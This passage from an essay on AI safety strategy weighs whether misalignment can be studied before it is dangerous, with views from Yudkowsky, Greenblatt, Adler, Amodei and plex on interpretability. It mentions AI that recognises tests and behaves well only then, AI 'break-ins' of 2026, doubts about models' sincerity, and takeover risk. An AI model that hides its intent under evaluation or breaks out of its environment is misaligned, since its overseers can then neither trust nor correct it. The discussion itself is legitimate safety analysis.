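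Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect the last level to be different. An experiment is safe only if the AI cannot kill everyone, and a capable AI may work out whether it is in such an experiment. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. Even if the person is the same, they know that ten dollars is not worth stealing. A rocket may shake differently in flight than on a test stand, as the January 2025 Starship did, but it does not recognize a test and behave well because of it.

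Greenblatt divides the problem by timing. If a type of misalignment appears early, researchers can study it in systems that are not yet dangerous. If it appears late, they can first get a lot of useful safety work out of earlier AI systems. The break-ins of 2026 are examples of the early case, since they were serious misbehaviour that people survived and studied. They also show how hard such study can be, because Anthropic had to withdraw its first judgement of its models' sincerity. The late case requires people to trust AI systems with the safety work, and Greenblatt thinks most of the difficulty lies in handing it over to systems that will do it well.

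Time to work with near-human systems also matters. One commenter on *The Problem*, an essay that argues for a view close to Yudkowsky's, estimated that three years of such work would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

Developers might also catch a misaligned system early and switch it off. Adler answers that the plan for catching it then has to work the first time, though he says he is torn because such a safeguard should help somewhat. Warnings also help only if someone acts on them. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, another page of their online companion, using the example of OceanGate, whose tourist submersible Titan imploded in 2023. OpenAI's staff received an alarm two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in and let the test continue.

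Telemetry helps engineers diagnose a rocket failure after it happens. If the AI failure that matters most cannot be studied afterwards, developers would need interpretability to find the fault before release, when they do not know what they are looking for. This is harder, and auditors with interpretability tools have so far had mixed results even on faults that researchers planted.

### Plex's objection

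Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. In 2025 he bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. If both estimates are right, interpretability would be ready at least three years after such AI, which is why he wants to speed it up. Anthropic's nearer goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

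Plex argues in *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* that faster progress in interpretability may also mean faster progress in the models themselves. At its peak, the space race took 4.4 per cent of the American federal budget. Plex thinks this was partly because landing a rocket on a chosen spot on the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Similarly, AI companies may fund interpretability because engineers who can see where a model works inefficiently can build a better one. As evidence, plex cites Hyena, a faster language model design whose developers drew on interpretability tests.

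The analogy's history is only partly right. In the replies to *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, one reader pointed out that launch vehicles took less than half of the Apollo budget, and that NASA tended to adapt existing military rockets. Another replied that satellites were useful to the military too. Plex answered that NASA would have received far less money without the military connection, even if most of its work had no direct use in war.

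Several replies doubted the claim about AI. One commenter did not think anyone had yet used interpretability to make a major advance in capabilities that would not have happened otherwise, and suspected that Hyena was not a good design anyway. The commenter thought researchers choose interpretability because its projects are well defined and give quick feedback, which may still be a mistake if the important problems are elsewhere. Others thought the influence was real but hard to trace, since the work of Chris Olah, who pioneered the field, had shaped how many engineers think about neural networks. Someone also suggested that the field attracts people because it trains them for well-paid jobs in ordinary machine learning.

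Plex has since reviewed the post and mostly stands by it. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, another critical essay, also lists advancing AI capabilities among the field's possible harms. Soares, posting as So8res, praises the research but thinks some of it may have to become private before it leads to serious capability gains.

Amodei's essay gives plex some support, because he writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability commercially, especially in industries that pay for explanations. Explaining a lending decision does not make a model more capable, but the revenue may fund work that does. It is also hard to separate repairing a model from improving it. Bau's laboratory edited an image generator that drew only men when asked for doctors, and the corrected version was fairer and a better product.

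Even if Plex is right about the side effect, interpretability could still be worth speeding up. Suppose dangerous AI is three years away and adequate interpretability is five years away. If extra research brings interpretability forward to three years and dangerous AI to two and a half, the gap shrinks from two years to six months. If it instead brings dangerous AI forward to one year, the gap is still two years, and everyone has less time to prepare in other ways.
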